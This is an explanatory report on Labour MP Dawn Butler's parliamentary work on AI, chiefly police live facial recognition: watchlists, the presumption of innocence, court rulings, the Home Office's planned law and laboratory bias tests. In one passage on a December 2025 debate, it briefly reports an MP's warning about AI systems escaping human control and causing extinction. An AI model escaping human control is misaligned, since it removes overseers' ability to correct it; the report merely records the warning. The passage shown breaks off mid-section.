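# Dawn Butler in Parliament on artificial intelligence and surveillance

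## Who Dawn Butler is and what her parliamentary record contains

Dawn Butler is the Labour MP for Brent East, in north-west London. Since at least 2023 she has used speeches, committee hearings, written questions and a bill of her own to press governments on artificial intelligence. Her main subjects are police use of facial recognition, software that repeats existing discrimination, and AI copies of people's faces and voices. Conservative and Labour ministers have answered her, but none of her proposals has become law.

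Butler entered the Commons in 2005 as MP for Brent South, lost in the new seat of Brent Central in 2010, won it in 2015 and moved to Brent East in 2024. TheyWorkForYou's *Dawn Butler*, a profile on a site that tracks MPs, gives the dates of her front-bench posts. She was a junior Cabinet Office minister, at first with the youth brief, from October 2009 until Labour lost office in May 2010. She held shadow equalities posts under Jeremy Corbyn from October 2016, with a break of some months in 2017, and left the last of them, Shadow Secretary of State for Women and Equalities, on 6 April 2020. Five weeks later she joined the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which later became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The House of Commons' *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee attendance for Session 2022–23* shows that she attended 22 of that session's 48 meetings, partly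 because she was absent from January to September 2022. She stood for the committee's chair in 2024, and said in her statement in UK Parliament's *Nominations open for Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Chair* that she began her working life as a computer programmer. Chi Onwurah, another Labour MP, now holds the chair.

### What a backbencher can force from a government

Butler has been a backbencher since April 2020. Backbenchers can usually get an answer from the government, but they can almost never force it to act. The parliamentary procedures they can use differ mostly in the kind of answer they produce.

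Ministers must give a published reply to written questions from MPs, but they do not have to disclose the information requested. In March 2024 Butler asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handles AI policy, about the role and annual cost of its Counter Disinformation Unit. According to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary material, the minister described the unit's role but withheld its cost, saying the figure would help hostile actors. When she asked the Home Office which companies had built an IT system for the Rwanda asylum scheme, and for how much, the department pointed to totals it had already published and refused a further breakdown. In May 2024 she asked about NHS contracts with the businessman Frank Hester. According to Parallel Parliament, the health department replied that it had run out of time to answer before prorogation,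 the formal end of a parliamentary session.

Still, a written answer gives an MP a department's considered wording, and the MP can then ask a second question about whatever the first answer left out. Butler did this on 9 December 2025, when DSIT answered her question about deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video or sound that show a real person doing or saying something they did not) and she tabled a narrower one.

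A minister answers an oral question in person in the Commons and then faces a follow-up, but can easily evade these questions too. In June 2025, an MP asked when the government would bring forward legislation on AI. Chris Bryant, then Minister for Data Protection and Telecoms, replied that proposals would reach the House as soon as the government had them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

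MPs can also interrupt a minister's speech if the minister gives way. Butler did so in September 2024, when she asked Peter Kyle, the Science Secretary, whether he agreed that companies needed "guard rails" to know their responsibilities. Kyle agreed that developers must build in safety from the start and, according to Parallel Parliament's text of the debate, added that the government was "setting statutory obligations" on those at the pioneering end of AI. His statement was firmer than most written answers, but it was not binding. Nine months later, Bryant could not give a date, and in December 2025 Onwurah told MPs that Kyle's successor had promised legislation where a need arose but had not committed to an AI bill.

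A Westminster Hall debate takes place outside the main chamber. It does not lead to a vote on the subject or change the law, but it gives MPs an hour or more to argue their case to a minister, who has to listen and then respond in the final speech. Ministers sometimes treat what they say there as a position they should keep. Butler spoke in the debate on police use of facial recognition on 13 November 2024. Thirteen days later, the Home Office minister referred to that debate for the government's view when answering a written question from the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale, as StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024) shows.

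Select committees can press harder, because several members question the same witness in one sitting and can return to a point. In late 2023 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the then Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the session would bring an AI bill. Her answer began with "No." That bluntness was not all due to the format, since Donelan had a settled policy against a bill and Bryant had no settled policy to report. Committees also publish reports, which set a deadline for the government to respond. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The government had two months to respond and may reject every recommendation.

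A private member's bill, meaning a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister, looks the most powerful of these instruments but usually changes the law least. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP speaks for up to ten minutes to introduce a bill and an opponent may reply. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes such bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". An MP can also introduce a presentation bill by its title, without a speech, but UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Presentation Bill)* notes that these rarely become law. Butler has used the Ten Minute Rule before, for a bill on who may use the title of nurse. It had its first reading on 11 February 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Nurse (Use of Title) Bill* (2025) lists no later activity. Her Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill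 came in the autumn of 2026. Butler (2026), in *Dawn Butler MP*, an article for the news site Left Foot Forward, asks the government to adopt it, which is the realistic way for a bill like this to become law.

### Her interventions since 2023

The table lists her exchanges with ministers on AI, biometrics and data, together with the 2026 bill. Written questions show the date of the answer. Ministers are listed with the office they held at the time, because Parallel Parliament attaches later posts to some old answers. For example, it lists Saqib Bhatti, who replied for DSIT in March 2024, as a shadow education minister. A dash means the listings name no answering minister or the type of proceeding does not call for one.

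| Date | Form | Department | Answering minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2023 | Speech and intervention, Commons debate on AI | DSIT | – |
| 14 March 2024 | Written question, Counter Disinformation Unit | DSIT | Saqib Bhatti, Parliamentary Under-Secretary |
| September 2024 | Intervention in a Commons debate, guard rails for technology | DSIT | Peter Kyle, Secretary of State |
| 13 November 2024 | Westminster Hall debate, police facial recognition | Home Office | Diana Johnson, Minister of State |
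| 14 July 2025 | Two written questions, company access to NHS patients' DNA data | Health and Social Care | Karin Smyth, Minister of State |
| 9 December 2025 | Written question, deepfakes and impersonation | DSIT | Kanishka Narayan, Parliamentary Under-Secretary |
| 17 December 2025 | Written question, follow-up to the above | DSIT | Kanishka Narayan, Parliamentary Under-Secretary |
| 10 February 2026 | Oral question, contracts with the data company Palantir | Defence | – |
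| 16 April 2026 | Westminster Hall speech, NHS Federated Data Platform | Health and Social Care | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Private member's bill, Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill | – | – |

Her part in the science committee's 2023 hearings on AI and facial recognition belongs beside these entries, although the table leaves it out.

This is a fairly short list for more than three years, and written questions are only part of it. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Butler*, a listing saved in June 2026, has nine from the Parliament that began in July 2024. Three went to the health department, three to the Home Office, two to DSIT and one to the housing department. Both DSIT questions are about AI. The Home Office questions are about the Rwanda IT system, applications from Syrians, and police protection for Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, not facial recognition. She also asked few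 written questions about AI in the previous Parliament. She sent DSIT six questions in 2023 and early 2024, the one on the Counter Disinformation Unit and five on the switch from copper telephone lines to digital ones.

Butler asked nine written questions in almost two years, which is low for a backbencher and shows that she seldom uses them. The count is a poor measure of her interest, because she asked the Home Office no written questions about facial recognition but put her case on it to a Home Office minister in person in November 2024. It also overstates how many different answers she received, since her two questions of July 2025, one about Palantir and the other about the British AI company Faculty, drew the same two-sentence reply. The listing stops in June 2026, before her bill.

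Counts of speeches can also mislead. Westminster Brief's *Dawn Butler* lists 53 parliamentary sessions in which she spoke, but the archive goes back only to May 2025, so it misses the 2023 debate on AI and the 2024 debate on facial recognition. Its 25 most recent sessions run from late October 2025 to June 2026. In two of them she argued a case about data or technology companies (the Palantir question and the speech on the NHS platform). In about eight of the others she seems to have been chairing and telling colleagues how much speaking time they had left.

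One of those eight is not evidence of Butler's own views, because she was in the chair. It was a Westminster Hall debate titled "AI Safety", held on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened it with a speech about AI systems that escape human control and might cause human extinction, and he called for an AI bill. Butler's contributions, as recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025) and Westminster Brief, were to set a three-minute limit on speeches and ask the front benches to leave Mohamed two minutes at the end. A chair calls speakers and keeps time but does not argue a case, so her silence on extinction does not count as dissent from Mohamed either. Her connection to the campaign group ControlAI is also weak evidence of her position on superintelligence. Its campaigners sat in the public gallery that afternoon, and eleven months later she named it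 among the organisations she works alongside, but she did so in an article about consent and likeness.

### How live facial recognition works

Much of what Butler says about policing concerns live facial recognition, software that scans the faces of people passing a camera and immediately compares them with a list of people the police are looking for. Several of the disputes about it depend on which step of the process a speaker has in mind. The process works as follows.

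1. Officers point a camera at a particular area, such as a stretch of pavement outside a station, and stream the video to the system.
2. The software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that encodes the face's features.
3. It compares that template with the templates of everyone on the watchlist, the set of face images that police load for that one deployment. National guidance from the College of Policing sets out which categories of people officers may look for, as the Home Office explained in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026).
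4. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. If no score passes the match threshold, the system reports nothing.
5. If a score does pass the threshold, the system sends officers an alert.
6. An officer compares the passer-by with the watchlist picture and decides whether to stop the person.

Police forces can change the threshold, as PoliticsHome reports. Lowering it catches more wanted people, including those in poor light or with a new beard, but also produces more false alerts, which are reported matches with someone who is not the person on the watchlist. Raising it flags fewer innocent passers-by but misses more wanted people. A longer watchlist also makes false alerts more likely, because the software checks each face against every entry and a passer-by may happen to resemble one of them.

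A small error rate can still produce many mistaken alerts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a given threshold and watchlist yield one false alert for every 10,000 people scanned. A camera that scans 50,000 people in a day will then produce about five false alerts. If five wanted people also walked past and the system flagged them all, half of the day's alerts would be wrong, even though the software handled 99.99 per cent of innocent passers-by correctly. Police and critics can therefore quote very different but accurate percentages about the same deployment, because one side divides the false alerts by all the faces scanned and the other divides them by the total number of alerts.

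In retrospective facial recognition, police already have an image of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a mobile phone or a member of the public, and search for that face in a stored database after the event. The Metropolitan Police compare such images with custody photographs, at first only some of them, and say that a human always reviews a suggested match. The force has also begun a six-month trial of operator-initiated recognition, in which a small number of trained officers on the front line or in custody suites use the software to help identify a person.

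The two main uses of facial recognition expose different people to error. A live system scans everyone who walks past, nearly all of them of no interest to the police, and a mistake means an officer stops someone in the street within moments. A retrospective search compares a suspect's image with those of people photographed on arrest, whether or not they were convicted, and a mistake can draw one of them into an investigation of a crime committed somewhere they have never been. Ministers do not always distinguish between the two. A Home Office answer of April 2024, reproduced in StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024), describes both in a single sentence that ends by claiming "very high levels of accuracy", without specifying whether this applies to the database search, the live scan or both.

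## Presumption of innocence, watchlists and the legal basis for facial recognition

Butler's main objection to live facial recognition concerns the point when officers approach someone because of an alert. She raised it on 13 November 2024 in a Westminster Hall debate that Sir John Whittingdale had secured. The Metropolitan Police first used the technology in August 2016, but according to Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition*, MPs had never openly debated it before.

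### The argument about innocence

Her argument, as Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024) records it, has four steps.

1. The software matches a passer-by with someone on a watchlist, and officers stop the passer-by.
2. That person must then show the officers that the match is wrong.
3. People are supposed to be innocent until proven guilty, but now they have to "prove their innocence", so the burden of proof has moved from the state to the individual.
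4. Neither Parliament nor the public has agreed to this, although the police are supposed to work by public consent.

Chris Philp, the shadow home secretary, interrupted to deny the third step. He said a match gives officers a reason to stop somebody and check their identity, but could never secure a conviction. He thought this was no different from an officer stopping someone who looks suspicious, except that the software was more accurate.

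Philp is right about criminal trials. The presumption of innocence is a rule that the prosecution must prove guilt in court, and a facial recognition alert does not change it. Butler also overstated the first step of her argument when she spoke of the machine saying that someone is guilty. An alert indicates only a resemblance, and some people on watchlists are missing persons who are not suspected of anything.

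But people in England and Wales also have a wider freedom, since they generally have no duty to carry identity papers or to account for themselves to an officer in the street. Butler's second step is a complaint about losing that freedom, and Philp's reply does not answer it, because he wants the technology for checking identities. David Davis, a Conservative, sided with Butler for this reason, saying that stopping people and asking for identity cards is not normal in Britain. As a complaint about lost freedom, her argument is stronger but less absolute, since police could already stop people on reasonable suspicion. James McMurdock, speaking for Reform, came closest to this position. He accepted that a match followed by a proper human check leaves a person's innocence intact, but warned of "an unofficial assumption of guilt".

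Some campaigners go further than Butler and object to the scan itself. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues that checking unwilling passers-by against custody photographs reverses the presumption of innocence. On that view, the scan wrongs everyone who walks past the camera, including the great majority whom no officer approaches. The courts accept that scanning interferes with private life, but the Court of Appeal called the effect on an unmatched passer-by negligible and refused to give it more weight on the grounds that many others were also affected. Butler's argument is about police stops, so that ruling does not settle it.

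Her fourth step is half right. It is too much to say that nobody has consented. Philp said that most people at his public meetings in Croydon thought the scanning a reasonable trade-off, though people who come to an MP's meetings are hardly a representative sample. The Home Office later reported strong support for the technology in its own consultation, along with demand for stronger safeguards. But Parliament had not consented. Whittingdale read out advice from the House of Commons Library that the UK has no dedicated legislation on facial recognition.

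### Reasonable suspicion and who goes on a watchlist

In reply to Philp, Butler asked what reasonable suspicion is, how the police had arrived at it, and whom they put on a watchlist. She said that the Metropolitan Police had hundreds of thousands of people on its system who should not be there. She also said that a watchlist could include people with mental health issues whom police consider vulnerable, and that anybody in the room could end up on one.

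These questions matter because how much suspicion an alert justifies depends on why the person was put on the watchlist. A correct match gives an officer a strong reason to act if a court has issued a warrant for the person, but it justifies very little if the police listed them out of vague interest.

Two months before the debate, the Metropolitan Police had adopted a new policy that answers some of her questions. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on that policy, sets out who may go on a watchlist. At a crime hotspot, officers may look for people they reasonably suspect of the kinds of offence common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders or public protection arrangements. They may look for missing people in places where they expect to find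 them. If specific intelligence suggests that a vulnerable person or a victim of serious crime will be at a location, they may in some circumstances add that person.

Butler was therefore right about vulnerable people but wrong to say that anybody could be put on a watchlist, at least in London. The force's earlier rules were looser and allowed police to list "associates" of people already on a watchlist, according to *Facial recognition fight*, a statement by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Butler gave no source for her figure of hundreds of thousands, which seems to refer to police records in general. Police have more faces to choose from because they kept records they should have deleted, but being in the records does not put anyone on a watchlist.

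The policy is closer to Butler's position on reasonable suspicion than to Philp's. Under the policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and should normally make further enquiries first. They are also generally expected to approach the person. An innocent passer-by can therefore face questions when the police do not yet have grounds to detain them, and may not realise that the police lack those grounds.

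Butler also asked Siân Berry, the Green MP for Brighton Pavilion, about private watchlists, where shops record people's faces as those of shoplifters and other shops then stop them without their knowing why. Butler's argument about the presumption of innocence is arguably stronger here than against the police. A shop can turn someone away without a charge or trial, so nobody has to prove the accusation.

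### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson's case, which Whittingdale described in the debate, is the hardest to reconcile with Philp's account. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past a police camera near London Bridge, and officers stopped him because the system had matched him with his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breach of bail. The brother's alleged offence was grievous bodily harm against Thompson himself.

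According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted they had the right man but kept questioning Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. A passport photograph on his phone eventually helped to establish who he was. Big Brother Watch says that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers checked him for scars and tattoos. Whittingdale, who had met Thompson, said it lasted 30 minutes.

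Everything Philp said about the presumption of innocence was true of this stop. Nobody charged Thompson, and officers compared the images before deciding what to do. Butler's second step was also true of it, because the officers left it to Thompson to resolve their doubts under threat of arrest, when those doubts should have weakened their case for keeping him there.

We cannot tell from one stop how often officers behave like this, and software is more likely to confuse brothers than strangers. The stop also took place under the force's old policy, so it cannot show whether the new wording on alerts has changed what officers do. But it shows that human review of a match is not enough to protect someone if an officer doubts the match but carries on anyway.

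### The legal basis, from Bridges to Thompson

No Act gives the police an express power to use live facial recognition. They rely on a collection of general powers and limits:

- **Common law.** Police have a duty to prevent and detect crime, and may obtain and store information for that purpose.
- **The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.** The police rely on this Act's rules about people they arrest, although, as Whittingdale pointed out, it does not mention live facial recognition.
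- **Data protection law.** The Data Protection Act 2018 treats biometric data as sensitive and restricts how police process it.
- **Human rights and equality law.** Interference with private life needs a proper legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate, and police must not discriminate.
- **College of Policing guidance.** This limits who may go on a watchlist. Jones (2025), in *Police*, a written answer by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones, added that forces must tailor each watchlist to a specific objective and review it before each deployment.

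Police rely mainly on the common law as their legal basis for using facial recognition. They cannot use it to justify "intrusive methods", such as entering private property or taking a DNA swab, for which they need a statute. In 2019 the Divisional Court held that scanning a face is not intrusive in this sense, because police do not touch the person or enter their property. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, a Labour MP, attacked the distinction in the 2024 debate. She argued that people would not accept police collecting fingerprints or DNA from passers-by, and asked why their faces should be treated differently. She was concerned with what police learn about people, and her question is a good one because the same court accepted that the software extracts information unique to each person.

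The 2019 ruling was in a case Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. Bridges lost, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules did not have the "quality of law" that human rights law requires. The court found that the rules left individual officers to choose who went on a watchlist, because the force could list "other persons where intelligence is required" as well as people it suspected or had warrants for. The force's documents also had no criteria for where the technology could be used. The court did approve of the automatic and almost immediate deletion of unmatched people's data, which it called a crucial safeguard.

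The Court of Appeal had already taken Butler's question about watchlists seriously, but its ruling did not oblige Parliament to act. The judges accepted that local policies could supply the missing rules and declined to design them, so a police force could correct the problem by writing a better policy.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police in May 2024, two months after the force had decided to review its facial recognition rules. The force settled the part of the claim that concerned Thompson's own stop and paid him, so no court ruled on whether the officers had acted lawfully. He and Carlo then challenged the force's new policy of September 2024, and the High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

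The judges decided that the policy did not leave officers so much discretion that use of the cameras depended on their will and not on rules. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) emphasises that the restrictions on why, where and against whom police may use the cameras work together, and that every deployment also needs authorisation and an assessment of whether it is proportionate.

The police won this case against a narrow legal challenge. The claimants accepted that police have the power to use facial recognition, did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and barely developed their point about race. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who wrote about the case, also stress how limited the legal issues were. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) points to significant questions that the challenge left unanswered.

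The "where" rule is fairly permissive. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Because the test is relative, roughly a quarter of the small areas in every command will pass on the crime rate alone, even where there is little crime. Others will pass because crime there is rising fast. Police can also use facial recognition on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, tried to show how much of London this opened up, but the judges refused to admit his reports because they did not help with the legal question. The judges also noted that many busy places are not hotspots, and said that the merits of the technology were not their concern.

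After the judgment, Big Brother Watch said it supported Thompson in seeking to appeal. In the group's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo says the cameras should be reserved for the most serious cases. No appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

### What the critics wanted instead

Most speakers in the 2024 debate thought the rules were inadequate, but they disagreed about how to fix them. The table also includes Liberty, a human rights group. Whittingdale quoted its call for a ban and rejected it.

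| Speaker or group | Main concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn Butler, Labour | People must clear themselves after a match, with no judicial oversight | Regulation, with EU-style prior judicial approval to be considered |
| Sir John Whittingdale, Conservative | The law is unclear | Clear rules in law, no ban |
| David Davis, Conservative | Uses spread without Parliament's approval | Specific legislation and judicial oversight |
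| Siân Berry, Green | Police and companies use it without proper legislation | Primary legislation, limiting police to the most serious cases |
| Bell Ribeiro-Addy, Labour | Intrusion, inaccuracy and discrimination | The same caution as for fingerprints and DNA |
| Bobby Dean, Liberal Democrat | Too many unresolved doubts | A halt until they are resolved |
| Chris Philp, Conservative | National rules could be clearer | Perhaps a power to make regulations, no halt |
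| Liberty | Human rights and built-in discrimination | A ban |

Philp was less keen on a specific law than Computer Weekly's report of an emerging consensus suggests. He saw "some merit" in clarifying the rules nationally, and he preferred a regulation-making power, which lets ministers write and update detailed rules without a new Act each time, so that the law could keep up with the technology. Davis worried about this kind of change. He recalled that the authorities had introduced number-plate cameras to track IRA terrorists travelling from Liverpool to London, and had then used them for a dozen other purposes without asking Parliament.

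Butler did not ask for a ban. She told MPs that she loved technology, and compared herself to the friend who stays sober on a night out so that everyone gets home safely. Prior judicial approval would address her worry about watchlists quite well, because a judge could refuse a list that was too broad, but it would do much less about her worry over the presumption of innocence. For example, it would probably not have spared Thompson, since his brother was on the list because of a court warrant and a judge would have had little reason to object.

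Philp overstated his objection to the EU model when he said that men wanted for rape in Croydon would still be free under it. The EU's AI Act allows police, with prior authorisation, to use live facial recognition to search for suspects in certain serious crimes, including rape. But the Act would make it difficult to run the roughly weekly deployments, with a long general watchlist, that Philp credited with the arrests.

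Liberty has since moved towards Butler's position. In its response to the Home Office's later consultation, it advocated a model inspired by the EU Act, with independent authorisation and a short list of permitted purposes in legislation.

### The Home Office's planned law

Diana Johnson, then the policing minister, closed the 2024 debate for the government. She said that data protection, equality and human rights law, common law powers and police guidance already governed facial recognition. She acknowledged "legitimate concerns" and promised several months of engagement. Senior officers had told her that the lack of a clear framework was holding back their use of the technology.

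That reason was prominent when Jones, by then the responsible minister, launched a consultation on 4 December 2025. Her statement, UK Parliament's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), presented a clearer framework as a way to support police adoption of facial recognition. The consultation paper, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, noted that Parliament had already set rules for DNA and fingerprints, a point similar to one Ribeiro-Addy had made.

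Meanwhile, ministers kept defending the existing law. Asked about the statutory basis for live facial recognition, Jones (2026), in *Police*, said there was "an established basis" and listed general Acts. In June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, she again relied on existing law and said the government had issued no specific guidance on the ethical use of surveillance technologies.

The government had promised to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks of its closing date in February 2026, but it published its response on 4 November, about six months late. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system" in need of clear and consistent laws. The Home Office thereby conceded much of what Butler and Whittingdale had said two years earlier, though without contradicting the High Court, which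 had found one force's policy lawful.

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, promised a law requiring police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. A new independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The government would also write a statutory code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses, including shops. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Jones, still the policing minister, would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, which she gave as an example of what the law should rule out.

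The government now proposes that police use the cameras only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". This goes further than the courts required. In 2019 Bridges's lawyers argued that police should need a reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that the people they sought would be at the location, but the courts did not think this necessary. The government's test is much weaker than the one the lawyers wanted, because in a city wanted people could be present almost anywhere. Its effect will depend on the evidence that the law requires. The Home Office's announcement does not include prior approval by a judge, which Butler had asked ministers to consider.

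The government has not yet laid its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but was waiting for the bill. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what the Act would contain and what ministers would leave to the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

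Police use of facial recognition is growing in the meantime. The Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count, and the government has put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans in England and Wales. When MPs vote on the technology, they will be deciding whether to restrict something police already use routinely. The Home Affairs Committee may give them more evidence first. On 25 November it opened an inquiry into technology in policing. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) says it will examine whether tools such as live facial recognition are delivering the benefits the government expects.

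## Misidentification, racial bias and automated discrimination

Butler's broadest charge against AI is that it risks "automating discrimination". She told the Commons on 29 June 2023 that it would become easy "just to accept what the system is telling us", and that people who were already marginalised would become more so (Hansard, 2023). In her article for The House magazine, *We must address AI's potential for bias* (PoliticsHome, 2024), she also warned of "accelerating" discrimination. Automated discrimination, as she means it, is unequal treatment that software repeats or enlarges because of its data, its design or the way people use it. It requires both that the software produce an unequal result and that somebody act on that result without asking enough questions.

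Her examples in 2023 came mostly from outside policing. She said that a nineteenth-century astronomer and mathematician devised body mass index to describe the average man, and that medical software relying on it will inherit its discrimination against women, Asian men and Black people. She also described passport software that wrongly reports a disabled applicant's eyes as closed. She had also raised body mass index in the science committee's hearings, and complained that no witness offered a way to rule it out or correct for it. Greg Clark, the Conservative who then chaired the committee, told MPs she had been "clear and persistent" in asking about biased datasets.

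Butler's article explains that a model that learns from biased data will reproduce the bias. The wording is almost identical to that of a letter by ChatGPT that she had read out in the 2023 debate. The explanation is sound, but it does not show which systems are biased, or by how much. Robin Millar, a Conservative, rejected it, suggesting that a system has no bias unless someone programs it in on purpose, and that people read bias into the results afterwards. Later tests of police software are evidence against his view, since they found large differences between ethnic groups that nobody claims the makers intended.

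Butler also accused the Conservative government of letting AI "off the leash", with a white paper that created no new legal duties and a data protection bill that would change the definition of personal data. Paul Scully, the technology minister, denied this. According to a Press Association report on LBC (2023), he said that the white paper's flexibility would keep it up to date and that existing regulators would apply its principles in their own sectors. His answer leaves open what standard those regulators would hold a biased system to.

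The data bill had not become law when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, so it fell. Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, left out the change to the definition of personal data that had worried Butler. But it loosened the rules on decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. People have the right to contest these decisions, and tighter limits remain where the software uses sensitive data. The looser rules make little difference to police facial recognition, because an officer is supposed to review every match.

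### Where unequal results come from

Police facial recognition can treat groups unequally because of the faces the software learned from, the match threshold, the watchlist or where officers set up the cameras. These causes need different remedies. Better training data, for example, would not correct a skewed watchlist.

Butler focuses on training data, the part of these systems that outsiders know least about. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 May 2023 that his team had tested the Metropolitan Police's software as a "black box", without knowing which faces its maker, NEC, had used to develop it (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Tests like this can reveal unequal errors but cannot trace them to the training data.

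Her argument about the watchlist was stronger. At the same hearing she asked Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, for a demographic breakdown. Chiswick said that the force selected people by type of crime, deleted each list within 24 hours of a deployment, and would never compile one in which 90 per cent of the people came from any one group. Butler asked how the force could know this if it did not measure it.

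It was a good question because false matches usually pair people of the same sex and ethnic group, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) notes. A list with many Black men on it therefore exposes more Black men in the street to mistakes, even if the software works equally well on everyone. Chiswick's assurance was also optimistic, since a list of people wanted by the police could easily over-represent men and Black people without anyone intending it. In the national arrest figures that the laboratory used, men account for 85 per cent of arrests, and Black people, who make up 4 per cent of the population, account for nearly 10 per cent.

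Chiswick said that the force chose locations based on intelligence about crime, such as robbery, gang violence and violence against women in Camden. Butler asked why the same reasoning did not apply to football. The force had used the cameras at Notting Hill Carnival but never at a football match, although violence against women rises around matches. Chiswick promised to think about it.

Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has since found that more than half of London's deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the city as a whole (London Assembly, 2026). That is weak evidence by itself, because many areas are above the average and the people who pass a camera in a shopping street often live elsewhere. But it is consistent with Butler's argument that the technology builds on existing policing. She told MPs in 2024 that the police were eight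 times more likely to stop and search Black men than white men.

### The laboratory's 2023 test

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, 405 participants mingled with the crowds at four deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were police cadets. Each participant walked past the cameras repeatedly, scanning a barcode each time.

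The researchers later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. They used a list far longer than any real watchlist because a short one would have produced too few false alerts to study. Mansfield divided the false alert rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000.

| Match threshold | Watchlisted participants recognised | Estimated false alerts per scan, list of 10,000 | Participants with a false alert on the full list (Asian / Black / White) |
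|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

Looser face-detection settings raised recognition at 0.60 to 89 per cent. With those settings, 12 of about 4,000 passes produced a false alert, a rate equivalent to 0.017 per cent, or about one in 6,000, when scaled to a list of 10,000.

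Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.60 or above. Chance could plausibly explain the gaps he saw, but he did not show that there was no difference. The system recognised 83 per cent of Black women on the watchlist and 90 per cent of everyone else. A gap that large would arise by chance 5.1 per cent of the time, just above the 5 per cent cut-off for significance.

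The lower recognition rate for Black women does not mean that they face more wrongful stops, because a missed match lets a wanted person walk on. The false alerts are more worrying, since they can get an innocent person stopped. At 0.60 with the looser settings, they involved seven people, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none was White, although White participants made 45 per cent of the passes. If everyone had faced the same risk, there would have been no White people among the seven less than 2 per cent of the time, but choosing this comparison after seeing the results makes it look more striking than it should.

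### Lowering the threshold to get more matches

In the November 2024 debate, Butler imagined an officer who was getting few matches at 0.6 and so lowered the threshold to 0.5, which misidentified more people. Mansfield did not test 0.5, but his results support her. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 raised recognition from 85 to 94 per cent, but it also more than quadrupled false alerts and spread them less equally by race. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with a false alert were Black, although Black participants made only 29 per cent of the passes, a statistically significant difference.

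The harm depends on the length of the watchlist. For a list of 1,000, which Mansfield considered typical of South Wales, he estimated that the differences at a match threshold of 0.56 would probably not matter in practice unless a very large crowd passed the cameras.

Butler did not show that any force had lowered its threshold in this way. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above and told the committee he believed the Metropolitan Police stayed out of the range where bias appeared. Whittingdale thought forces were generally behaving responsibly, but agreed with Butler that nothing required them to. In February 2026 Jones confirmed that the Home Office had not set a limit on the proportion of misidentifications it would accept from live facial recognition.

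### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Philp was much more reassuring in that debate. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that the Bridges case had set a standard of one misidentification per 1,000 people stopped, and that the actual rate was about one in 6,000. Since roughly 70 to 75 per cent of stop and searches are unsuccessful, he concluded that facial recognition was 4,500 times less likely than stop and search to result in an inappropriate stop.

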